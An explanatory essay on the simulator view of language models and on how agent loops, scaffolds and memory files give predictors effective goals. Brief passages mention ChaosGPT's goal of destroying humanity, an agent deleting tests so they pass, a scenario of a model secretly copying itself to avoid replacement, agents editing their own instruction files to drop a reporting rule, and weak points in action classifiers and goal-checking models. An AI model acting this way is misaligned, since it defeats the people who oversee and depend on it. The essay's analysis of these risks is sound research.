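# Simulators and agentic scaffolding: how a predictor in an agent loop can acquire effective goals

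## Predictors, simulators and the characters they simulate

A language model is a program, nearly always a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers then wrap the model in ordinary software, called a scaffold, which gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions it writes and returns the results.

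A predictor is any model trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. Users say that an agent built on a predictor is trying to fix a bug or book a flight, and this description often predicts the agent's behaviour well. Yet the predictor has no evident stake in whether the bug gets fixed, and if it has no goals, it is unclear what goals the agent can have. This matters for safety because a system that persistently pursues an outcome can do damage even if none of its components prefers that outcome.

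The models in use in 2026 are far from pure predictors because they have had extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The pure predictor is still the place to start, because its training is simple enough to reason about exactly and because post-training starts from it.

### Next-token prediction and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) formally describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Given the tokens so far, called the context, it returns a probability for every token that could come next.

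Training scores each prediction by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text of $T$ tokens the total is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a sentence in the corpus ends with the two tokens "hot" and "tea". The model gave "hot" a probability of 0.5 and then, with "hot" in the context, gave "tea" 0.25. The loss is 0.693 for the first token and 1.386 for the second, for a total of 2.079. If the model had given "tea" 0.5 as well, the total would have been 1.386. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

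Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that after some context the corpus continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.765 for a model that predicts 90/10 and 0.693 for one that predicts 50/50. Log loss therefore pushes the model to reproduce the spread of continuations, whereas a machine built to pick the best option would choose "tea" every time.

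To produce text, a small program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and calls the model again. This process is called autoregressive sampling. The network stays the same from call to call and only the context grows, so a model that only predicts the next token can generate a letter, a proof or a novel. Because each token is drawn at random, two runs from the same opening usually produce different stories.

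Sampling puts the model in a position it never occupied in training, because it now reads its own output as though somebody else had written it. One comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators* gives a version of an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, using chess as the example. An early ChatGPT, annotating a game, might write that the queen had been captured when it had not. Later moves then treated the capture as fact, and the game stopped making sense. Another commenter replied that human prompts are odd text too, and that sampled text is at least optimised to resemble the training data, so errors need not accumulate. The mechanism seems real, but it does not follow that long outputs must collapse.

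### Inferring the author

Most of the text in a training corpus was written by people with a goal, such as selling a lawnmower or winning an argument. A predictor that can work out who is writing and why will predict the next sentence better. Andreas (2022) tested this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whom the text did not identify.

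Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the one-third shares in the original articles. A linear classifier, given only the network's internal state at the fifth token, identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles the network had not seen. When he fixed the network's initial state at the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

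So the network had inferred a hidden author, and the inference affected what it wrote. Andreas claims that real language models also sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations then cause the text that follows. Part of his evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron learned to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and setting its value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

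Context also affects goals. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong, a standard prompt produced truthful answers about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither of these prompts contained the answers. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, and Andreas acknowledges that the evidence covers narrow slices of belief and desire in the models of the time.

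The toy network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs. Its articles contradicted one another, as the texts in its training data did, and any coherent views were those of the author it was modelling at the time.

### The simulator thesis

*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), builds a general account on this split. AI safety theorists had sorted possible systems into agents, which pursue objectives; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; genies, which carry out commands; and tools. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, could act like any of these under the right prompt but did not reliably fit any one category. The essay calls such a model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. A simulated character is a simulacrum that behaves as an agent.

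On this account, the trained network is like the laws of physics, and the text it continues is like a configuration that evolves under those laws. The laws of physics govern a student sitting an exam, but we attribute a bad mark to the student, who is one particular configuration, rather than to the laws. Conway's Game of Life is a simpler example. A fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and a pattern called the glider moves across the grid, although nothing in the rule refers to gliders or movement.

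The prediction orthogonality thesis follows from this. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. It adapts the older thesis that intelligence and goals can combine in any way, and adds the premise that agents are in principle predictable. The same model can simulate a chess master or a weak player, and it can simulate characters with opposing goals, such as an arsonist and a firefighter, in one scene. A better predictor simulates the weak player's mistakes more accurately, but doesn't make the character better at chess. The predicted events also don't have to favour the character. Ambitious villains in fiction tend to fail because of some oversight, so a good predictor of fiction will include one when it continues such a villain's story.

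The thesis concerns what is possible. Which characters actually appear depends on the corpus and the context. *Simulators* adds in a note that the thesis holds only if the trained network actually predicts, rather than doing something else that happened to score well in training.

### Why prediction training rewards no outcome

One might still suspect that the network itself is an agent whose goal is to predict text correctly. *Simulators* argues that we would then expect it to steer conversations towards easily predicted text, try to improve itself, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

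The argument against this is that ordinary prediction training contains no rollouts, which are sequences that a model generates by acting and that are then scored by their results. In prediction training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token and incurs a loss, and the next token then comes from the corpus whatever the model predicted. If a network slightly overrated dull words in order to make later text easier to predict, this would not put those words into the text. The later text would get no easier, and the habit would slightly increase the loss each time, so gradient descent would gradually remove it. Because the loss depends on how well each prediction matches the corpus and never on the prediction's consequences, training does not select for preferences about consequences.

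A language model in pre-training can't avoid hard predictions, because the corpus determines what comes next. Other training methods lack this safeguard. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The essay describes a generator trained on anime that always hid its characters' hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could leave them out because it controlled the content of its images.

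The argument is good, I think most readers of the debate would agree, but it is narrower than it first looks.

Later positions in a text can use computations the network made at earlier positions, so gradient descent also shapes the earlier computations to be useful later. The essay acknowledges this in a note, and the researcher Alex Turner emphasizes it in the comments. This undermines the claim that the objective concerns only the next token, but not the claim about consequences, because the later text stays fixed whatever the network computes.

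Deployment is a harder case because a published forecast can change what it forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI whose stock-price predictions lead investors to buy or sell. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling, and a proper scoring rule then no longer guarantees honesty. Pre-training on historical text never rewards a model for exploiting this, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the behaviour could still arise through generalisation when a model trained on past data knows that it can influence the outcome. The lack of a training incentive is therefore evidence against the behaviour but does not rule it out.

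Some recent methods also break the premise that pre-training involves no rollouts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts each token, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the corpus. *RLP* (2025) rewards a sampled thought by how much it raises the probability of the true token. Both methods reward generated text for its effect, but only its effect on predicting a token that the corpus has already fixed, so neither rewards changing the world. Post-training goes much further and rewards whole sequences that the model generates.

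### Does the network really simulate?

In the comments under *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka calls the core thesis wrong. He draws on Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a person can write the product of two primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying, but a model reading from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes. Habryka expects a network that does such work to contain a lot of machinery that doesn't resemble any author's mind, much as an actor thinks about lighting and period detail that the character knows nothing about.

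Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defends the essay on a more modest reading, in which we can guess what a base model will write by working out which real-world process most probably produced the context, and then what that process would write next. He offers this as a first approximation to the model's behaviour and makes no claim about the network's insides. Habryka accepts that the method gives reasonable predictions, but objects that it mostly restates the training task.

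Shah's reading seems the right one to use from here on, but it leaves open what happens inside the network. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a training objective does not describe the thinking it produces. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy weakens both the dismissal of a model as "just" a predictor and the inference that a network trained only to predict can contain nothing that works towards a goal.

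### Role play without a player

Shanahan and colleagues apply the simulator view to dialogue agents, by which they mean a language model in a turn-taking program with a prompt that describes a character. They recommend treating whatever the agent says about its wishes or fears as role play. They consider an improviser a better comparison than an actor, because an actor has settled on a part in advance.

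Their illustration is the game of 20 questions. A user asks the agent to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. At the end, the agent names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the agent may name a different object that also fits. Each answer narrowed a range of candidates, but the agent had not chosen an object at the start. They propose that character works the same way, with the agent maintaining a spread of possible characters and the conversation ruling some of them out.

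"Role play with large language models" defines the simulator as the network together with the sampling procedure and the user interface. It states categorically that the simulator has no agency, and no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". Threats that a user coaxes out of a chatbot therefore show only that the corpus contains people who make threats, not that the simulator is secretly scheming.

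The game only partly supports the claim. It shows only that the object was not fixed in advance in a system that had nowhere to store it. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent with a hidden monologue could write the object down, and that commitment would then constrain every answer. They limit their account to base models. They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects this account, and acknowledge that the line between simulator and character may start to break down.

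### Effective goals

An effective goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards even when circumstances change. The outcome may be represented anywhere in the system, such as in the network's weights, a line of the prompt or a file on disk. Defining goals by behaviour is useful because arguments about what a system "really" wants tend to stall. The definition draws on Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, which describes an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. We can therefore test for an effective goal by changing the starting point, putting an obstacle in the path, and checking whether the system still reaches the same outcome.

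A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an effective goal in a limited sense. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the room goes cold while the reading stays high, so the effective goal is a sensor reading, and a warm room is a usual side effect. A chess program is a stronger example. If it loses its queen, it looks for another way to win, even against opponents and in positions that its programmers never saw. However, it only steers the game, and does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

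A character can also have an effective goal within a scene, and the evidence for it is of the same kind as for the chess program. Suppose a base model receives the opening of a story in which a detective means to catch a smuggler before the ferry sails. If the next sentence says that the road has flooded, a capable model will probably have her find a boat. Her goal is much more fragile than the chess program's, since a new chapter heading can end it, and the same network would continue the smuggler's side of the story just as readily. A character's declared aim can also differ from the effective goal of the text. In a moral tale, the villain plots to win, but the story keeps moving towards his defeat however his circumstances change.

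Critics object that a definition like this is too broad. It would include a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl whichever way one pushes it. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports that the theorist Francis Heylighen excludes such cases by counting only systems far from equilibrium. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that even a broken thermostat can be said to have the goal of doing whatever it does, and turns to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion of asking whether talk of goals is useful for explaining the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, and that a model of a system's goals can only fit the system better or worse.

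Much of this is true. Whether a system has an effective goal depends on which disturbances one tries, so anyone who claims it has one should specify them. For the detective, the disturbances all occur inside the text, and so does everything she achieves. This changes when a program connects the text to the world. Shanahan and colleagues warn that if an agent can send email or access a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and that a user who has sent real money to a real account will find little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a part.

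## How a program turns a predictor into an agent

The scaffold that connects a model's text to the world, which developers also call a harness, can be a very short program. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes it as sitting between the model and its environment. Inside the scaffold, the model still only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens.

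### The parts of the loop

A run starts from the goal text, usually a sentence or two from a user. A prompt builder combines this text with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored memory and a record of the run so far. The program sends the combined text, called the context, to the model and samples an output. A parser then checks the output for an action in a fixed format, such as a command to run. If there is one, the program executes it and captures the result, called the observation, which might be a file's contents or an error message. The program then adds the output and the observation to the record, builds a longer context and calls the model again. A stopping rule ends the cycle, typically when an output contains no action or the run reaches a limit.

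```
history = empty
repeat up to max_turns times:
    context = render(goal, memory, history)
    output  = sample(model, context)
    action  = parse(output)
    if there is no action:
        return output
    if permitted(action):
        observation = environment(action)
    else:
        observation = "permission denied"
    history = history + output + observation
return "turn limit reached"
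```

Write $g$ for the goal text, $m_t$ for the memory, $h_t$ for the history before call $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Leaving aside permissions, one cycle is then

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \mathrm{render}(g, m_t, h_t))$$

$$a_t = \mathrm{parse}(y_t), \qquad o_t = \mathrm{environment}(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, y_t, o_t)$$

The neural network appears only in the first line. The rest is ordinary code, apart from the environment, which has its own state that actions can change. If an action deletes a file, a later attempt to open it returns an error.

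An agent differs from a character in a story in where its observations come from. When a base model continues the tale of the detective and the smuggler, it writes both her decision to take a boat and what happens when she does. In an agent loop, the model writes the decision and the environment supplies the result. The program has to stop sampling once the action is complete, because a base model would otherwise continue and invent a plausible result.

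The loop also differs from prediction training in that the model's output changes what it reads later. During training, the corpus fixed the later text regardless of what the model predicted. The weights stay fixed during the run, so the loop does not train the model to prefer any consequence of its output.

The behaviour of the whole system follows from these equations. The probability that it takes action $a$ is the total probability of all the outputs that the parser would turn into $a$:

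$$\pi_g(a \mid m, h) = \sum_{y \,:\, \mathrm{parse}(y) = a} p_\theta(y \mid \mathrm{render}(g, m, h))$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to outputs that explain why the tests should run and then contain the test command, and 0.3 to outputs with the command alone. The system then runs the tests with a probability of 0.8. That probability depends on the weights, but also on the goal text, the prompt builder and the parser. Changing any of these three can alter what the system does while the weights stay the same.

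### One run, call by call

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* traces a run of the loop inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user's request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", takes four model calls.

| Call | New in the context | What the model writes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, tool descriptions and the request | A command to run the tests | Runs the command and records three failures |
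| 2 | The command and the three failures | Requests to read auth.ts and its test file | Returns the contents of both files |
| 3 | The text of both files | An edit to auth.ts, then the test command again | Changes the file, reruns the tests and records that all three pass |
| 4 | The edit and the passing results | A message reporting the fix, with no tool call | Ends the run and shows the user the message |

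Each row lists only what is new, but the context for the fourth call also contains everything from the first three. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and that each request is stateless, meaning it does not rely on the server having stored the conversation. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 100,000 tokens and the whole run sends 2.55 million. Caching lets the server reuse earlier computation, which keeps the computation needed for sampling roughly proportional to the length of the conversation.

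So the model doesn't need to carry an intention from the first call to the fourth. The document it receives at the third call contains a request for a repair, three test failures, and the faulty code. Even a pure predictor would very likely continue that document with an edit to the code. Claude's extensive post-training probably makes the edit both more likely and better.

The program controls much of the run. The model wrote the test command, but the program determined whether the command ran and what text came back. If the user's settings had blocked the command, the model would have received a rejection message instead of test results. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the run had been limited to two turns, the program would have ended it before the edit, with all three tests still failing.

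We can check this run for an effective goal by considering what would have happened if conditions had been different. If the edit had repaired only two of the three tests, the fourth context would have contained a failure, and a capable model would probably have written another edit. If the bug had been in a different function, the run would still have tended to end with passing tests. But the agent depends on the test report in its context, much as the thermostat depends on its sensor. If someone had broken the test runner so that it always reported success, the first call would have returned three passes, and the agent might well have told the user that there was nothing to fix.

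### Changing only the goal

Suppose the tests now pass, and a developer wants to know whether they would catch a mistake. She starts a new run with the request "Change auth.ts so that at least one test fails, without editing the tests". The weights, the tools and the program are the same as before.

The first test run reports that everything passes. Under the old request the agent would stop here, but under the new one it has to introduce a bug. It can finish once a test fails, a result that would have sent it back to work under the old request. The same history leads to opposite actions because the probability of stopping after a clean test run is high under one goal text and low under the other.

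Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, a copy of the early agent program Auto-GPT that somebody had given the goal of destroying humanity. Auto-GPT ran on GPT-4, and other users were using the same model to research products and prepare podcasts. Herd judged ChaosGPT too stupid to get very far, but he found its plans frightening to read.

The swap shows that the goal text determines the outcome, at least among the outcomes the model is able and disposed to produce. It extends the prediction orthogonality thesis from characters in a text to a system that acts. It also fits LessWrong's wiki entry *Language model cognitive architecture*, which describes the model as a "cognitive engine" and attributes the whole system's goal-directedness to the other components.

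Changing $g$ shows only how behaviour depends on $g$. It does not show that the weights contribute no aims, because any aims they bring to every run stay the same when $g$ changes. For example, a taxi driver who takes each passenger where they ask to go may also be working for the fare, and he may route every trip past his cousin's petrol station. Comparing a trip to the airport with a trip to the docks would not reveal these aims, because the driver has them on both trips.

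A model's weights affect how it interprets a goal. "Make the tests pass" does not specify whether deleting the tests would count, so whether the model repairs the code or deletes the tests depends largely on what it has learned. Explicit constraints can reduce this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, which documents a command for setting long-running goals, recommends writing them into the goal, such as that no other test file may change.

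A model's weights can also lead it to refuse the goal. Anthropic's loop has a separate stop code for refusals, so the program can detect them. If a model accepts one goal text and refuses another, something in the model distinguishes them. It is debatable whether that is an aim, but it affects outcomes and isn't in the goal text.

A better way to test what the weights contribute is to keep the goal and the scaffold fixed and change the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking the model what it would do is no substitute. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent actually in that position would learn of the replacement from a cheerful email about a software update, mixed in with emails about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would present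 copying itself as an option. They argue that the inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing all differ between the two situations, so the model's answer may not predict its behaviour as an agent. They call their evidence preliminary and consider this an open empirical question.

### ReAct

Researchers put language models into loops before 2022, often with reinforcement learning or extra filtering. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *ReAct* that prompting alone could be enough. They used PaLM-540B, a large base model from Google, without changing its weights. The prompt contained one to six worked examples, each a transcript of a person solving a similar task, and the model continued the transcript for a new task.

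They added a kind of action, called a thought, that does nothing to the environment. A thought is a line of free text, such as a plan or a note that one step is complete. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context and $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. The added text can make a large difference to a predictor's output. In one household game, an agent without thoughts failed to register that a sink contained no pepper shaker and kept producing actions that made no sense. A written note that the sink is empty makes searching elsewhere a more natural continuation.

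The game was ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which an agent carries out tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. On 134 new games, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts and 57% on average across the six. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the examples, the best prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated store with over a million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

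On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the ReAct loop scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of failures by hand, they found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures without actions and in none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They suspected that the decoding method caused this, because it always chose the most likely token. That would make sense for a predictor, since a transcript that has already repeated itself several times is likely to do so again.

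*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. It reports that performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came mainly from the close similarity between the worked examples and the new task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could disrupt performance. The success rates may still be correct, but on this account the agent was largely continuing a familiar pattern, and its apparent pursuit of a goal would be fragile outside it.

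The strength of the model mattered too. With two smaller versions of PaLM, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After Yao and colleagues trained those models further on 3,000 successful transcripts, ReAct became the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it did better than the 62-billion-parameter model had with any prompting method before this training. Because the loop stayed the same, these gains came from the change in weights.

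### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The loop spread beyond research labs when Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). ReAct had needed examples of each kind of task, whereas Auto-GPT asked the user for a role and some goals in plain English. It gave GPT-4 access to the internet and a searchable store of earlier text. The project's description, in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, promised that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

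Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI at about the same time. Its main addition was a list of subgoals, all of which the model wrote from a single goal set by the user. The program took the first task from the list and asked the model to carry it out. It then asked the model for new tasks based on the result and the user's goal, had it reorder the list, and started again.

Kahn reports, however, that the first version of BabyAGI did not execute its responses, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says that the agent can "pretend to execute tasks". In the equations, $o_t$ came from $p_\theta$ and not from an environment. If the list included a task such as phoning ten customers, the model could write a plausible account of the calls, and the program would plan the next tasks from that account. The objective persisted from cycle to cycle, but the system could change only its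 own account of the world. Other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

The early agents cost a lot to run relative to what they accomplished. Kahn notes that continuous loops of GPT-4 calls could quickly become expensive, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told him that accidental charges were the most immediate risk. BabyAGI's loop had no natural end because every completed task could generate more. Errors also accumulate over a long run. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the agent never repairs a mistake, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time.

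Herd had predicted an internet full of such bots within a year. In a later comment he acknowledged that progress had been slower than he expected and gave two main technical reasons. The first was that people seldom write out their reasoning step by step, so ordinary training text had not taught models to do it well. Improving this took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1. The second was that agents struggled to read web pages from their underlying code until models could process images of the screen. He added that developers had been more interested in building better models than better agents. If his first reason is right, the early scaffolds already had roughly the right design, and post-training later supplied much of what they lacked.

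### Coding agents in 2026

Claude Code and Codex still run the basic loop. A turn in Codex can involve hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user with no tool call in it. Bolin points out that this message may be a question, so the agent has not always finished the work when a turn ends.

The prompt builder now adds more text than it used to. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of which files the agent may change, any instructions from the developer and the project, and a note of the current folder. The server puts a system message, the tool definitions and general instructions before that, and marks messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should have. A request such as "add a diagram" therefore comes at the end of a long document, most of which the user did not write. Changing the goal line leaves the rest of this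 text in place, which is another reason not to attribute everything the agent pursues to that line.

Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Much like a ReAct thought, a written plan changes nothing in the project, but it becomes part of the context for later calls and makes some actions more likely than others.

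Claude can set the goal for another loop by calling a tool that starts a sub-agent. Part of the parent loop's output, $y_t$, becomes the sub-agent's goal text, $g$, and the user may never read it. The sub-agent starts a fresh conversation without seeing the parent's, and only its final message returns to the parent, as an observation. Anthropic also offers agent teams, in which several separate sessions share a task list under a lead and can message one another. It describes these teams as experimental and leaves them off by default.

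Other code restricts what the loop can do. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, which is where recent versions start, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Developers can add hooks, which are their own code that runs at set points and can, for example, reject a command before it executes. They can also cap a run's turns or spending, and the spending cap includes sub-agents. Anthropic's developer kit sets neither cap by default, so an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

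A command called /goal changes the rule for ending a run. Normally, a run ends when the working model writes a message without a tool call. With /goal, the user states a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and after each turn the program sends this condition and the conversation to a second, smaller model. If the second model judges that the condition is not yet met, the program starts another turn and gives the working model the reason as guidance, even if the working model has written that it is finished.

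In this arrangement, some of the persistence comes from a few lines of code that would behave the same way with any model in the loop. The weak point is again the sensor, because Anthropic says the second model cannot run commands or read files, so it judges only what the working model has brought into the conversation. The second model can also end the goal by ruling that the condition is impossible to meet. If the working model goes several turns without using a tool, the program stops the loop and returns control to the user, with the goal still set.

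## How memory lets a goal outlast a single model call

A simulated character lasts only as long as its text. When the program stops sampling the story of the detective and the smuggler, the network does not continue the chase. Generating the story did not change the weights, and the next call may be about something unrelated. But text is easy to save. If someone gives the model the saved story a month later, the model can resume the chase where it stopped, because the text contains the detective's aim.

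An agent's scaffold does this saving automatically. In the equations for the agent loop, the prompt builder combined the goal text and the history with a memory, $m_t$. The model's own output can change that memory:

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{update}(m_t, y_t, o_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is again the model's output and $o_t$ is the observation. A sentence the model outputs on Monday can therefore be in its input on Friday.

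The simplest form of memory is the running history, which coding agents such as Codex resend with every call. This keeps the goal in the model's input throughout a single run. However, the history can outgrow the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once), and a new session normally starts without it.

### Notes and skills in two systems from 2023

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all of them played by the same language model. Each character had a log, in plain English, of what it had seen and done. The logs soon became too long for a prompt, so the program scored every entry and retrieved those with the highest scores:

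$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The program scaled each term to lie between 0 and 1. Recency decayed with time, the model rated importance, and relevance measured how close the entry's meaning was to the current situation. Suppose a character is talking to a neighbour about the weekend. A note about this morning's breakfast might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and a two-day-old note about planning a party 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.0. The program would then include the party note in the prompt and leave out the breakfast note.

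Park and colleagues gave one character, a café owner, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, she invited twelve characters, the news spread, and five of the twelve turned up. Her intention lasted through many model calls because the program kept retrieving notes about it. The model also wrote daily plans and general conclusions about her experiences, and the program stored these in the same log as her observations.

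Some philosophers think that agency requires a past of this kind. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that an agent's actions and goals always depend on its abilities, its surroundings and its "accessible history" (what it has learned and achieved as an individual). A Mars rover fails their test because people prescribe what it does. They conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that combining the design of *Generative Agents* with tool-using modules might be a way to build one. Their standard for agency is stricter than the standard for having an effective goal, which a thermostat can meet with no history.

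*Voyager* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, stored programs instead of notes. GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing code. It proposed a task for itself, such as making a pickaxe, then wrote a program for the task and revised it when it failed. Once another GPT-4 call judged the task complete, the system saved the program in a skill library with a short description. For later tasks, the system retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions, and new programs could call old ones.

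A skill library mostly preserves methods rather than goals. A stored program for making a pickaxe doesn't give the agent a reason to make one. Voyager's overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, came from a fixed prompt. But stored skills do affect which plans the model treats as feasible, and so which tasks it is likely to propose next.

### Instruction files that the agent can edit

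OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, which describes a research group's experience with several of these agents, attributes an agent's lasting identity to text files and conventions in its working folder.

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the agent's files. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and limits, and USER.md records the user's preferences. The program puts all three into the context in every session. It loads MEMORY.md, which holds lasting facts and decisions, only in the user's private chats. Daily notes go into dated files that the agent can search, and skills have a separate folder. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* tells the model: "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity lives in these files."

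The agent may edit the files that instruct it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by telling the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and asks it to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* tells the agent to update AGENTS.md or a skill whenever it learns a lesson, and to document its mistakes so that it does not repeat them. It also allows the agent to revise USER.md and MEMORY.md without asking. An agent that follows these templates therefore helps write the instructions it will receive in later sessions. It can also remove the request to report changes to SOUL.md, because that request is in the same file.

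Files can preserve a goal even while no model is running. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* gives the example of a report that the agent must compile and send every Friday at 4 pm. The user writes the order into AGENTS.md, and a scheduled job starts a session with a short message pointing to the order. Between sessions, the goal exists as a few lines of text and a scheduled job. If the user replaced the model on Wednesday, any competent substitute would probably still send Friday's report. The guide advises users to set up the scheduled job as well as the text, and not to assume that the agent will remember spoken instructions.

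### Stored text and active text

Saving an instruction does not ensure that it affects what the agent does. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give a formal model of the difference. They describe the state of a scaffold at any step as

$$s = (C, M, \pi, D)$$

where $C$ is the text in the context window, $M$ is the memory store, $\pi$ is a set of on-off settings and $D$ is the set of documents that the program has just retrieved. A model call changes $C$, a memory write changes $M$, a retrieval changes $D$, and a tool call may change any of the four.

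An instruction is active in a state if it is present where it can affect the next model call. For an agent that is supposed to protect its user's privacy, the privacy rule is active if it is in the standing prompt. If the rule is only in the memory store and nothing has retrieved it for this call, it is inactive, and the model chooses its next action as if the rule did not exist.

Most tasks combine a goal with at least one constraint, so both have to be active when the agent acts. Perrier and Bennett write $\Diamond p$ for the claim that $p$ is active at some step within a given stretch of the run. Then

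$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$$

but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the goal is in the context only at even-numbered steps and the constraint only at odd-numbered ones. Every pair of neighbouring steps then contains both, so the agent gets a full score for what Perrier and Bennett call weak persistence. Its score for strong persistence, which requires both at a single step, is zero. An examiner who asked about each rule at a convenient moment would get correct answers, yet the agent would never take an action with both rules in view.

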